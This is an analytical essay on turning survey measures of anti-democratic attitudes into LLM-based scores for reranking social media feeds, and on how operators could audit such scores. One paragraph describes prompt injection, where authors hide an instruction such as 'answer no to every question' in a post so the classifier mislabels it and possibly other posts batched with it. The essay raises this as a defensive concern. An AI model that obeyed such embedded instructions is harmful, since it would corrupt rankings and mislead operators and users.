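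Reranking posts on X changed feelings toward the other party by about two degrees. In a statistical analysis by Voelkel and colleagues, each point of reduced animosity was associated with roughly 0.22 points less support for undemocratic candidates. On that basis, the X experiment might have reduced such support by about half a point out of 100. The experiment would have been far too small to detect a change of that size. This is a very rough estimate, since it assumes the relationship is causal and the same on a feed as in a survey.

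An operator could fairly object that a feed works every day, while each participant in the megastudy saw one short exercise. After two weeks, the average effect on animosity had shrunk to 32% of its original size, and the effect on support for undemocratic practices to 7%. Voelkel and colleagues think lasting change probably needs repeated exposure, and they name feed algorithms as a promising way to provide it. But repetition would help democracy only if the feed repeated something that affects democratic attitudes. The treatments that worked best on those attitudes corrected false beliefs about opponents or showed what happens when democracy collapses, and moving hostile posts down does neither directly. Jia and colleagues ran the one feed experiment that measured support for undemocratic practices, and no feed changed it significantly.

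### What an operator can call democratic

An operator could defend using the megastudy's own definition as a core. The operator could call posts "anti-democratic" if they urge a party to reject an election it lost, defy court rulings, prosecute journalists to protect its politicians, or close polling stations where its opponents live, or if they urge violence against those opponents. Most Americans in both parties reject such acts, but the operator would still need to define violence more clearly than the survey does.

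Support for undemocratic candidates is harder to classify. The attitude matters, but a post that promotes it may be an ordinary appeal to vote for someone who has also proposed defying the courts. An operator that downranked every such appeal would be campaigning against the candidate. It would do better to score the proposal to defy the courts, not the appeal for votes.

Distrust, social distance, opposition to compromise and mistaken beliefs about unemployment need other names. So does partisan animosity, unless an operator will argue that mutual respect is part of democracy itself, whatever its effects. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt make a serious version of that argument in *How Democracies Die* (2018), which counts "mutual toleration" among the norms that keep a democracy alive. By this they mean accepting that rivals have an equal right to compete for power and to govern. A voter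 can give the other party zero degrees on the thermometer and still accept that it won. On the megastudy's thermometer and money game, that voter would score as a worse democrat than one who feels quite friendly towards the other party's supporters but thinks they shouldn't be allowed to vote by post.

An operator may still want to reduce hostility, which can spoil friendships and make a feed miserable to read. It could score hostile posts separately, call the score "partisan hostility", and tell users that moving such posts down made people in one experiment slightly warmer towards the other party. This evidence doesn't show that the change made anyone more committed to democracy.

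## How survey questions become a codebook and then a score

An operator that has settled its list of attitudes can't yet use it to rank a feed. Survey questions are written for people to answer, so somebody has to turn them into rules for scoring posts. In the published work, the question changed twice during that process.

The survey measures whether a person holds an attitude. The codebook of Jia and colleagues is for rating how far a post would promote that attitude in its audience. The later field experiment on X used prompts to test whether a message expresses it. These three results can differ for the same post. A false report that thousands of ballots were invented may lead readers to reject an election, even if its author doesn't think they should and never suggests it. A gloating post about closing the other party's polling stations expresses support for an undemocratic practice,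 but it may disgust readers and turn them against the practice.

### From attitudes to features of a text

The team started with 10,000 political Facebook posts from January 2023, from the pages of politicians, parties, government bodies and similar accounts. It grouped them by engagement and sampled from each group, which gave 405 posts with 24 to 92,520 interactions. Each post's eight ratings, from 1 (no presence) to 3 (strong presence), add up to between 8 and 24.

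The raters looked for features of the text rather than judging what a post would do to its audience. That judgement is hard to make, and they had nothing to check it against because the experiments measured the effect of whole feeds, not of single posts. Some of the features came from the survey definitions. Others emerged while the two raters were developing the codebook, including "emotion or exaggeration", which ended up in the prompts for all eight variables.

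Some variables changed considerably between the survey and the codebook. In the survey, social distance concerns things like having close friends in the other party. In the codebook, it covers any terms that increase distrust, insecurity, hate or prejudice, along with events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting. Social distrust and opposition to bipartisan cooperation keep separate definitions, but their factors and scoring rules are word for word the same. A rater who relied on the factors alone would give every post the same rating on both variables, and the total would count that rating twice.

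### Two posts scored by the written rules

Jia and colleagues print all eight prompts, so anyone can score a post by hand. Here are two invented posts to score. The first is calm: "Our party lost the vote for governor. The legislature should set the result aside and choose the governor itself. It can meet on Tuesday." The second is angry and defends a correct count: "The Republican crooks are lying AGAIN!!! Every single ballot was counted twice and they LOST. Never trust these people!"

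| Variable | How the prompt assigns points | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration. One gives 2, both give 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Name-calling or emotion without support gives 2; support with both gives 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | Same rule, applied to violence | 1 | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Support without name-calling or emotion gives 2; support with both gives 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
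| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration. One gives 2, both give 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Social distrust | Same rule | 1 | 3 |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust or hate give 2 without emotion or a damaging event, 3 with both | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | A partial account of facts or a stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration. One gives 2, both give 3 | 2 | 3 |
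| **Total** | | **9 to 11** | **18 to 22** |

The calm post contains no insult, strong emotion or exaggeration, so it gets the minimum of 1 on six variables. It gets a 2 for biased evaluation of facts because it takes a side on a controversial issue. No rating fits the eighth variable, support for undemocratic practices, which the post was written to trigger. A 1 requires that none of the factors is present, but the post does support an undemocratic practice. A 2 requires that the post not support one, and a 3 requires support, name-calling and emotion together. The rater has to pick one anyway. The other seven ratings add up to 8, so the total is 9, 10 or 11.

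The angry post contains name-calling and emotion, which is enough for a 3 on animosity. It doesn't support undemocratic practices or violence, but it gets a 2 on each for its tone. "Never trust these people" reduces trust, and together with the emotion, this gives the post a 3 on both opposition to cooperation and distrust. It also gets a 3 on biased evaluation of facts, so the six clear ratings add up to 16.

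The codebook's rules give the post no score on the other two. On undemocratic candidates, it can't get a 1 because it contains name-calling and emotion, and it can't get a 2 or a 3 because it supports no such candidate. On social distance, it has the distrustful terms and the emotion but no damaging event, and the rule doesn't cover that combination. If each of the two could get any score from 1 to 3, the total lies between 18 and 22.

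However the gaps are filled, the angry post scores at least 7 points worse than the calm one. A feed sorted by this score would therefore put the calm call to overturn an election above the angry defence of the count.

Emotion alone can make a post's score worse. Suppose a governor writes, "Heartbroken for every family who lost a home in last night's tornado." The post insults nobody and takes no side, but its emotion is enough for a 2 on six of the eight variables. The total is at least 14, again worse than the calm post's.

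Jia and colleagues can fairly reply that they built the model to reduce partisan animosity, and an angry, insulting post probably does make readers more hostile than a dry proposal about the legislature. The order of the first two posts is sensible if the score is meant to measure hostile language. The team also expects others to refine the codebook, and says its work doesn't depend on the exact version. Filling in the missing combinations would take an afternoon. But the tone clauses are a more serious problem for an operator that calls the total a measure of anti-democratic attitudes, because an author who wants to overturn an election can improve her score by removing exclamation marks.

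### What agreement between raters can establish

The main evidence for the codebook is its inter-coder reliability, the degree to which independent raters who apply it give the same scores. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the raters disagreed, and D_e is how much they would disagree if all their ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than the shuffled ratings would, and negative when they agree less than that. For the total score, the two raters' alpha was .895, which is high.

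The separate variables had lower alphas. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least .8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between .667 and .8. Five of the eight variables fell below .8, two of them by only .002. Support for partisan violence was the lowest, at .697.

The total was more reliable than any single variable. This is common with sums, because opposite disagreements on different variables can cancel out. But several of these variables also count emotional tone, so two raters who agree that a post is emotional have already agreed on a point in each of those ratings. The total may be reliable partly because it counts tone repeatedly.

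None of this bears much on validity. Two people told to count exclamation marks would agree almost perfectly, but that wouldn't show that exclamation marks are anti-democratic. Two careful raters could likewise agree on every rating of the invented posts above and still rank them in the wrong order.

The raters had also adapted the scale into the codebook. They knew what they had meant by "exaggeration" and had presumably talked through the hard cases. Their high agreement doesn't show that two strangers, or one conservative and one liberal, would give the same ratings from the written rules. An operator would need agreement among raters who didn't write the codebook, because they will be the ones applying it.

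### How well GPT-4 copied the human ratings

In Study 2, Jia and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could take over the rating. They wrote one prompt per variable. Each prompt gave the variable's name, its definition and the factors, and asked for a rating and a reason, with no worked examples. The team used 205 of the posts to refine the prompts and kept the other 200 for the test.

The model and the humans agreed well on the total score. The rank correlation was .75, alpha was .78, and the average difference was about 1.2 points. That difference is considerable because most posts were near the bottom of the scale, which runs from 8 to 24. On average, humans gave 79.2% of posts a 1 on any given variable, so the average post had fewer than two ratings above 1 and a total only 1.7 to 3.3 points above the minimum.

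The results for individual variables were much more uneven. Accuracy in the table is the share of posts where the model's rating exactly matched the human rating.

| Variable | α, two human raters | α, GPT-4 and humans | Accuracy, GPT-4 | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | .905 | .865 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | near zero | .725 | .815 |
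| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | .900 | .840 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | .975 | .885 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | .810 | .689 | .890 | .850 |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | .790 | .790 |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | .775 | .790 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .756 | .507 | .560 | .790 |

Agreement was lowest on support for undemocratic practices, the variable closest to what most people mean by "anti-democratic". Jia and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such posts. The human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on this variable and on support for undemocratic candidates, which made the model hard to calibrate.

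Rarity explains part of this, because a few disagreements can sharply lower alpha when nearly every post has the same rating. But rarity can't explain the low accuracy. GPT-4 matched the humans on 72.5% of posts, disagreeing on 55 out of 200, while a program that answered 1 every time would have matched them on 99%.

The human raters probably gave a 2 to two posts, and GPT-4 gave a 2 to the same two and 55 others, which would fit these figures. The 400 ratings would then consist of 341 ones and 59 twos. Two ratings drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 341 × 59 / (400 × 399), or .252, while GPT-4 and the humans would disagree on 55 of the 200 posts, or .275. Alpha would be 1 − .275/.252, about −.09. The published alpha has the same absolute value to two decimal places, so the model's agreement with the humans was probably slightly worse than chance.

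This may be because GPT-4 followed the scoring rule, under which any post that contains name-calling or emotion gets a 2, even if the post doesn't support anything undemocratic.

If so, the human raters were the ones who departed from the rule. The rule for partisan animosity uses the same two factors, name-calling and emotion. Many test posts must have scored above 1 on animosity, because otherwise an alpha of .806 would be impossible with disagreement on 9.5% of posts. By the written rule, nearly all of those posts should also have scored at least 2 on undemocratic practices, but the humans gave 99% of the sample a 1. They seem to have sensibly asked whether the post supports anything undemocratic and ignored the clause about tone. Jia and colleagues say the prompts use exactly the same coding scheme as the human raters did, but that description must be incomplete for this variable.

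The variable on undemocratic candidates supports this explanation. It was just as rare, but GPT-4's accuracy on it was .975. Its rule gives no points for tone alone, since both a 2 and a 3 require support for such a candidate. Jia and colleagues don't draw the connection, and a single comparison can't prove it. The gap between the two variables was smaller for GPT-3.5, an older model the team also tested, so the choice of model matters too. Rerunning the first prompt without its tone clause would be an easy way to test the explanation.

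The model and the humans agreed well on support for partisan violence, even though it has the same rule as undemocratic practices. If both used only ratings of 1 and 2, an alpha of .730 with 90% accuracy implies that about a quarter of all the ratings were 2s. The humans probably did apply the tone clause to this variable, so that most of those 2s mean a post was rude or emotional, because it's hard to believe that a quarter of popular posts from American political pages in January 2023 supported violence. An operator that reported a 25% rate of "support for partisan violence" from these ratings would badly mislead people.

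Jia and colleagues correctly point out that mistakes on the two rare variables hardly affect the total, because human raters also scored those variables 1 almost every time. That reassures a researcher who wants to reproduce the human order of posts, but an operator also needs to know whether GPT-4 can recognise a call to reject an election. The correlation of .75 provides almost no evidence of this, because differences in the total come almost entirely from the other six variables. Such calls may become common in the weeks after a disputed vote, when an operator would most want to catch them, and a test on posts from a quiet January can't show how well GPT-4 would detect them then.

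GPT-3.5's rank correlation on the total was .76, almost the same as GPT-4's. But its alpha was much lower than GPT-4's for violence (.356 against .730) and higher for biased evaluation of facts (.737 against .507). An operator that replaced one model with the other and checked only the correlation would miss these differences.

### The rule of four factors in eight

For the field experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues rewrote the prompts and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was fast enough to score posts while a participant waited for the feed to load. With each prompt, the model labels up to ten posts yes or no for whether they express a particular attitude. A post's score is its number of yeses, from 0 to 8, and the researchers treated a post as anti-democratic or hostile if it scored at least 4.

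The new prompts improve on the old ones by dropping the factors for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. They also remove the gaps, since every post gets a yes or a no. But they keep two of the broad clauses as explanations. The prompt for social distance still mentions terms that increase distrust, insecurity or hate. The prompt for biased evaluation of facts still mentions discussing a controversial issue from a political stance, which describes plenty of ordinary political argument.

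Under these prompts, the calm post from the earlier example would probably get two yeses, for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of facts, so it would score 2 and stay where it is. The angry post would probably score 3, for animosity, social distance and biased evaluation of facts. If the model also labels "Never trust these people" as opposition to cooperation or as social distrust, the post reaches 4 and moves down. The revision narrows the gap between the two posts, but the angry post, which defends the count, is still closer to the cut-off.

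The arithmetic of the cut-off also favours some attitudes over others. When Piccardi and colleagues examined which factors tend to appear in the same posts, they found three groups:

- support for undemocratic practices, for partisan violence and for undemocratic candidates;
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation, on its own;
- partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts.

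The last group has four factors, so a post can reach the cut-off of four without any of the others. The first group has only three, so a post that endorses violence, defying the courts and a candidate who promises both would score 3 and stay in place unless it also showed another factor. A post that supports violence will often also count as supporting undemocratic practices, because the definition of those practices includes encouraging political violence, but these two factors alone leave it below the cut-off.

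People who call for violence usually show openly that they despise their targets, so many such posts will also contain the extra factors. The rule is most likely to miss cold, practical threats, which may well be more dangerous. An example is a post that gives the time a county clerk leaves her office and says that somebody should explain to her what certifying the result will mean.

The factors that appeared most often in participants' feeds were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity. The public description of the study, University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), gives a different impression because it mentions calls for violence and for jailing the other party's supporters as examples of what the tool moves down. Those are among the rarer and more serious items on the list, and under the rule neither would be enough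 on its own. The researchers have since chosen a more modest title that better describes what the classifier mostly finds. The November 2024 preprint had "Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity" in its title, but the revision a year later became Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

A cut-off also lets small errors have large effects. The experiment moved a flagged post down by its position times its score times 10. A post in third place with four factors would move down 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places, while the same post with three factors wouldn't move at all. One wrong answer from the model can therefore determine whether the post moves. A slow answer can also keep the post in place, because the system waited at most eight seconds for each answer and recorded the factor as absent if none came.

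The system also scored only text, which included the words of the post, the words of any post it quoted, and the title and description of any linked article. It would have missed a threat in a photograph or video. If a user quoted a threat to condemn it, the model would have received both the threat and the condemnation, and would have had to distinguish the user's own words from the quoted ones.

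Piccardi and colleagues compared one part of this system with human labels: the smaller model that first picks out political posts. On 300 labeled posts, it scored .913 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the political posts a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct. For the eight factors, they cite the high correlation in the earlier study. But that study tested different prompts, which asked a different question on a three-point scale, and the correlation was for a sum of ratings that included tone. That correlation can't establish how often the model is right when it answers yes to the new prompts.

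Classification errors don't undermine the experiment's main result, which is that moving down the posts this classifier flagged made participants feel warmer towards the other party. The errors do matter when someone wants to say what those posts had in common, or when an author asks why hers was flagged.

### Errors and political bias in model annotation

Wrong labels can also distort what an operator says about its feed. Claims such as "our score flags both parties equally" and "hostile content fell by a tenth this year" would rest on the model's labels, which depend on seemingly harmless choices such as which model to use and how to word the prompt. An operator could try five prompts and publish the one with the most even-handed result without thinking of this as cheating.

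The model may also be biased towards a party, which average accuracy can hide. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that language models have known biases and may have others that nobody understands yet. Replacing "Republican" with "Democratic" in the angry post above should leave the score unchanged, but the prompts don't guarantee this.

Such a bias could help explain one result of the X experiment. Before the intervention, the classifier flagged 34.25% of the political posts in Republican participants' feeds and 28.54% of those in Democratic participants' feeds. The Republicans' feeds may have contained more hostility, or the model may have made more mistakes about the posts that Republicans see. These percentages aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

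A small bias in the model could create a gap between the two sets of feeds. Suppose 20% of the political posts in each set deserve a flag, and the model catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining posts in the first set and 12% in the second. It then flags 18% + 4% = 22% of the posts in the first set and 18% + 9.6% = 27.6% in the second. That gap is about as large as the one on X, although the two sets are equally hostile and the model classifies roughly nine posts in ten correctly. Only human ratings of posts from both sides, by raters from both sides, could reveal the bias.

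Jia and colleagues also warn that the model in their method may do badly on posts that require knowledge scarce in its training data. Its fit with people's values may also change over time, so a check made one year may not hold the next. In their test, they ran GPT-4 at a setting that allows some randomness, so the same post could receive different ratings on different days. Piccardi and colleagues reduced this problem by fixing the random seed and storing each post's score for reuse, although this also preserves any wrong scores.

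Authors may also attack the model directly through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the text the model is supposed to judge, such as a line telling it to answer no to every question. On a live feed, people who lose readers because of the score would have a strong reason to try this. When a single prompt contains ten posts, as in the X experiment, an instruction in one might also change the answers for the other nine without their authors knowing.

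## How an operator could choose and audit the definition

Jia and colleagues published their prompts, so critics can explain why an angry defence of an election count may score worse than a calm call to overturn it. Outsiders would struggle to find such a fault if an operator kept its prompts, weights and test results private. An operator that wants outside checks has to plan for them before the score goes live, which it could do in six steps.

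| Step | Who does it | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose and the value premises | Senior management | The aim, the idea of democracy behind it, and what would count as failure |
| 2. Compare rival constructs | Social scientists draft them; citizens chosen by lot pick one, or none | The candidates, the posts on which they differ, and the panel's vote and reasons |
| 3. Test the codebook | Raters from both parties and from the groups most affected, none of whom wrote it | The codebook, and the raters' agreement on each variable, within and between parties |
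| 4. Check the model | An outside auditor | Error rates for each variable and each group, with margins of error |
| 5. Vary the weights and thresholds | The operator's engineers, with the auditor repeating the runs | How many posts move under each setting, with examples |
| 6. Log changes and hear appeals | Engineers keep the log; reviewers outside the ranking team decide appeals | The log, and the number and outcome of appeals by party |

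An operator should choose the definition before building a classifier, because a team that has already built one will be tempted to pick whichever definition the classifier handles best. The team should also set the standard before it sees the test results, because afterward it can always find a standard the classifier meets.

### Choosing between definitions

The operator has to specify its aim in the statement of purpose, because aims that sound alike can require different scores. If it wants to protect elections, it should look for posts that threaten the officials who count the votes or urge people to void a result. If it wants its users to be less hostile to one another, insults matter more.

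Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. They argue that people often seem to be disputing the procedure when they really disagree about the construct, and that expressing a dispute about values in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. When a construct is essentially contested, they want developers to say which understanding of it they are measuring. An operator might write, "We count attacks on elections, courts, civil liberties and physical safety, but not dislike of a party," which a user could disagree with without knowing any statistics.

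One of their examples shows the harm a convenient substitute can do. American health programmes used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these models predicted patients' future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, just as testing how well a model copies human ratings won't reveal that the ratings partly measure tone.

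Jacobs and Wallach therefore recommend seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. The questions in the table apply them to a democracy score.

| Kind of validity | A question about the score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the highest-scoring posts look anti-democratic to ordinary readers? |
| Content | Does the score cover bans on protest, and does it leave out distrust of strangers? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with a separate, well-tested measure of the same thing? |
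| Discriminant | Can it tell opposition to democracy from anger? |
| Predictive | Do election offices receive more threats after high-scoring posts about them spread? |
| Hypothesis | Do scores rise after a politician refuses to concede, as most theories would lead one to expect? |
| Consequential | What do authors and readers do differently once the score affects reach? |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so these criteria are not pass-or-fail. They also warn that agreement with a poorly tested measure creates false confidence.

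Social scientists could run each candidate definition on the same few thousand posts and show the panel where the results differ. This is more useful than asking citizens to vote on wording alone, because people agree about democratic principles much more than about cases. The candidates should include the full eight variables, a narrow definition covering only attacks on elections, courts, the press and physical safety, and a list the citizens write themselves. The panel should also be able to choose no definition, with posts ordered by date. If the operator overrules the panel, it should publish its reasons next to the panel's.

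### Whose ratings the model follows

Raters who apply the same codebook will still disagree, so somebody has to decide whose ratings count. Most developers use a majority vote, often without noticing that this is a choice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that makes the choice explicit. Lam, Hancock and Bernstein, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on the democratic attitude model.

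Their software learns to predict how each rater would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance six conservatives and six liberals. The software randomly picks raters who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median of the averages, so that one unusual jury can't decide the outcome.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, but by 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. With jury learning, the average error was 0.61, and the errors for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.65. An operator that published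 only the 0.90 average would hide that its model predicted one group's judgements much less accurately than another's.

The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed 13.6% of the decisions on average, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual.

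The mix of jurors can decide whether a post is moved down. Suppose the software predicts that Democratic jurors would rate a post 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 3 and Republican jurors 1.4, and the operator moves posts down at an average of 2. The post stays with six jurors from each party, for an average of 1.9, and with seven Democrats and five Republicans, for an average of 1.98. With eight Democrats and four Republicans, the average is 2.07 and the post moves down. Gordon and colleagues call the nearest jury that would reverse a decision a counterfactual jury. An author whose post was moved down could use it to see how much the decision depended on who was on the jury.

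Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try other compositions. That would suit a feed. However, the jurors are only predictions of how people would judge a post, so they don't deliberate, and no real person reads the post. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxicity, and predicting people's views on attacks on courts may be harder. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy. Whoever assigns the seats still makes a political choice, but publishing the composition lets other people see it.

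Equal numbers of raters from each party are a sensible start for testing a codebook, but they are not enough, because Black voters, election workers and people who organise protests may recognise a threat or a figure of speech that others misread. The operator should also report agreement separately within and between parties. If raters agree closely within each party but disagree between parties, the codebook's wording leaves room for their politics to affect their ratings, and more training may not fix that.

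### One audit with invented numbers

Once the codebook has passed, the auditor can test whether the model treats the two sides alike. The auditor draws political posts at random from authors on side A and side B, at most one per author. A panel with equal numbers from both parties reads the posts without seeing the model's answers. A post goes into the test only if most panel members from each party call it acceptable, meaning it shouldn't lose reach. The auditor collects 500 such posts from each side, then runs the model on them.

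The model flags 20 of the posts from side A, or 4%, and 50 of the posts from side B, or 10%. The calculation is short:

gap = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.016

95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.016 ≈ 0.029 to 0.091

The gap is 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 2.9 to 9.1, so chance in the choice of posts is an unlikely explanation. If the operator had announced a maximum gap of 2 points beforehand, the model would fail, because the whole interval is above 2. If each side wrote a million acceptable posts a day, the model would wrongly move down about 40,000 from side A and 100,000 from side B.

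Skipping the panel and comparing how often the model flags each side's posts overall would be much cheaper, but the two sides may post differently. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, compared 261,501 original posts about the 2024 American election on X. Republican-leaning posts had slightly higher toxicity scores than Democratic-leaning ones, with medians of 0.144 and 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was statistically significant, but Singh and colleagues call such effects negligible. Replies to Democratic-leaning posts were more toxic than replies to Republican-leaning ones, so the comparison also depends on which posts an auditor counts. Toxicity is also different from opposition to democracy, and software assigned both the scores and the party labels. These figures give an auditor reason not to assume that the right gap in flags is zero, though they can't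 show how large a gap would be fair.

Suppose that 10% of one side's posts and 20% of the other's deserve a flag. On both sides, the model catches 80% of the posts that deserve a flag and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 12.5% of the first side's posts and 20% of the second's, a wider gap than the one in the audit, even though its error rates are the same for both sides.

Equal flag rates can just as easily hide a bias. The next table uses the audit's false-alarm rates and assumes that more of side A's posts deserve a flag.

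| Share of all the side's posts | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve a flag | 17% | 10% |
| Correctly flagged, if the model catches 80% of these | 13.6% | 8% |
| Wrongly flagged, at 4% and 10% of the rest | 3.3% | 9% |
| Flagged in total | 16.9% | 17% |

An operator could truthfully announce that its model flags both sides equally, even though an author on side B who has written something acceptable is two and a half times as likely to lose readers as one on side A.

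Even when auditing errors, the operator has to choose which measure should be equal across groups. Jacobs and Wallach describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. When the underlying rates differ between groups, an imperfect system generally can't satisfy both standards. In the example of the model with identical error rates, a flag is correct 64% of the time on the first side and 80% on the second. Equal false-alarm rates seem the better standard for a feed, because they protect people who have done nothing wrong, but the operator should announce that choice in advance.

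The audit leaves out every post on which the two parties' majorities disagree, and bias may do the most harm there. The auditor should report how many posts were excluded from each side and how the model treated them. A separate test has to cover posts that both majorities call anti-democratic. These posts are rare, so the auditor would have to search for them, and a small sample would give only an imprecise estimate. If the model caught 80 of 100 from one side and 70 of 100 from the other, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point gap would run from about −2 to 22. Acceptable posts also require a large sample. With false-alarm rates of around 4% and 6%, measuring the gap to within one point would take about 3,600 posts from each side.

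The auditor should repeat such tests for each variable and for groups other than parties. A total score can perform well even when one of its variables is useless. The auditor should also score the same posts twice to check that the results match. Jacobs and Wallach call this consistency test–retest reliability and mention a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that act as judges. If 60 of 1,000 posts cross the cut-off on a second run with nothing changed, the number of readers those posts reach depends partly on chance.

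### Where a false alarm comes from

The audit shows that the model flags posts that both parties accept, but not why it flags them. The model may not follow the codebook, the codebook may not fit the construct, or the construct may not match the public's view. Auditors can check for each of these failures, and each needs a different fix.

To separate them, the auditor could take the 70 flagged posts from the invented audit and give them to trained raters who follow the codebook to the letter. If they wouldn't flag a post, the model has departed from its instructions. Social scientists could then read the posts that the raters did flag and judge whether each one promotes anything in the construct. If it doesn't, the codebook is at fault. The remaining posts fit the construct but the panel considers them acceptable, so the disagreement is about the definition itself. The results might look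 like this:

| Source of the flag | Side A | Side B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model departed from the codebook | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| The codebook caught a post outside the construct | 7 | 25 | 18 |
| The construct covers something the panel accepts | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Here the codebook accounts for 18 of the 30 extra flags on side B. Perhaps it gives points for emotion, and side B's acceptable posts happened to be angrier that month. A better model would not remove those 18 flags, and might add more if it followed the faulty rule more closely.

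Only the disagreement over what the construct should cover is about democracy rather than engineering. A panel can't settle it by outvoting the experts, because a majority in each party may be wrong to accept a post, such as one demanding a ban on an unpopular group's marches. The operator has to decide whether its purpose is to apply the public's standard or to protect something from the public, and state this in step 1.

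### Settings, changes and appeals

A score that passes these tests can still depend on settings that few people would defend. The engineers should rerun the ranking with different weights, cut-offs and lists of variables and count which posts move. Suppose the full eight-variable list moves 1,000 of 10,000 political posts down, the narrow core moves 300 down, and 280 posts appear in both groups. Then 720 posts lose readers only because of the contested variables. The operator should publish a sample of those posts, with the authors' names removed, and explain why each should rank lower.

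The engineers should also vary λ, the amount of engagement the operator will give up for the score. If λ is very low, a biased model and a fair one produce nearly the same feed, and neither model does much for democracy. Raising λ makes every error in the model affect the feed more, so an audit at one value is weak evidence about the feed at another.

Operators adjust their rankings often, so an audit can be out of date within weeks. To help auditors keep track, an operator could log each change to the model, prompts, weights or cut-off, with the date, the reason, and the expected and actual effect. It could also promise to make no changes in the month before an election except in an emergency, and to log any it made. It would have to repeat the main tests whenever it replaced the model, since two models with the same overall accuracy can fail on different variables.

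Authors can appeal only if they know that the score changed their post's ranking. The operator could send them a notice that names the variable and quotes the rule. A reviewer would then apply the codebook without seeing the model's answer. If reviewers kept reversing flags under one rule, the operator would send that rule back to the panel. But appeals are a poor substitute for random samples, because persistent and well-connected people appeal more.

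Openness also helps people evade the score, since an author who reads the prompts can reword a threat until it passes. The operator could reasonably publish the codebook, so that authors can read the rules applied to their posts. It could then give the exact prompts only to auditors and researchers and keep the test posts secret.

### Who could do the auditing

No single auditor is well placed to answer all three questions. The table compares possible auditors, and the legal powers it lists are those under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

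| Auditor | Independence | Access | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | None from its own interests | Everything, even before launch | Its own policy and its yearly risk assessment |
| Paid auditor under Article 37 | Limited, since the operator chooses and pays | Internal documents, staff and systems | Compliance with the Act |
| Researchers under Article 40 | High, though they need the operator's data | Public data, or internal data if a regulator approves | Research on systemic risks in the EU |
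| Researchers with browser extensions | High | The feeds of volunteers, mostly on computers | The volunteers' consent |
| Citizen panel | High if an outside body draws the lots | Only what the organisers show it | Whatever the operator or the law grants |
| Regulator | From the company, less surely from politics | Power to demand data and explanations | Enforcing the law |

Paid auditors seem best suited to checking whether the model follows the codebook, because they can inspect the system from the inside. Social scientists outside the company can check the codebook against the construct, and a citizen panel can say whether people recognise the construct. Researchers with browser extensions can check whether the feeds people receive match what the operator says it does, which the others may miss.

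Only the operator can run tests before a launch, so its own tests are necessary, but it also decides what they cover. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. An operator could similarly leave a democracy score out of its risk reports, perhaps by calling it an experiment.

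### What paid auditors have checked so far

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend improvements (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). Nearly all of the 19 reports in the first round contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

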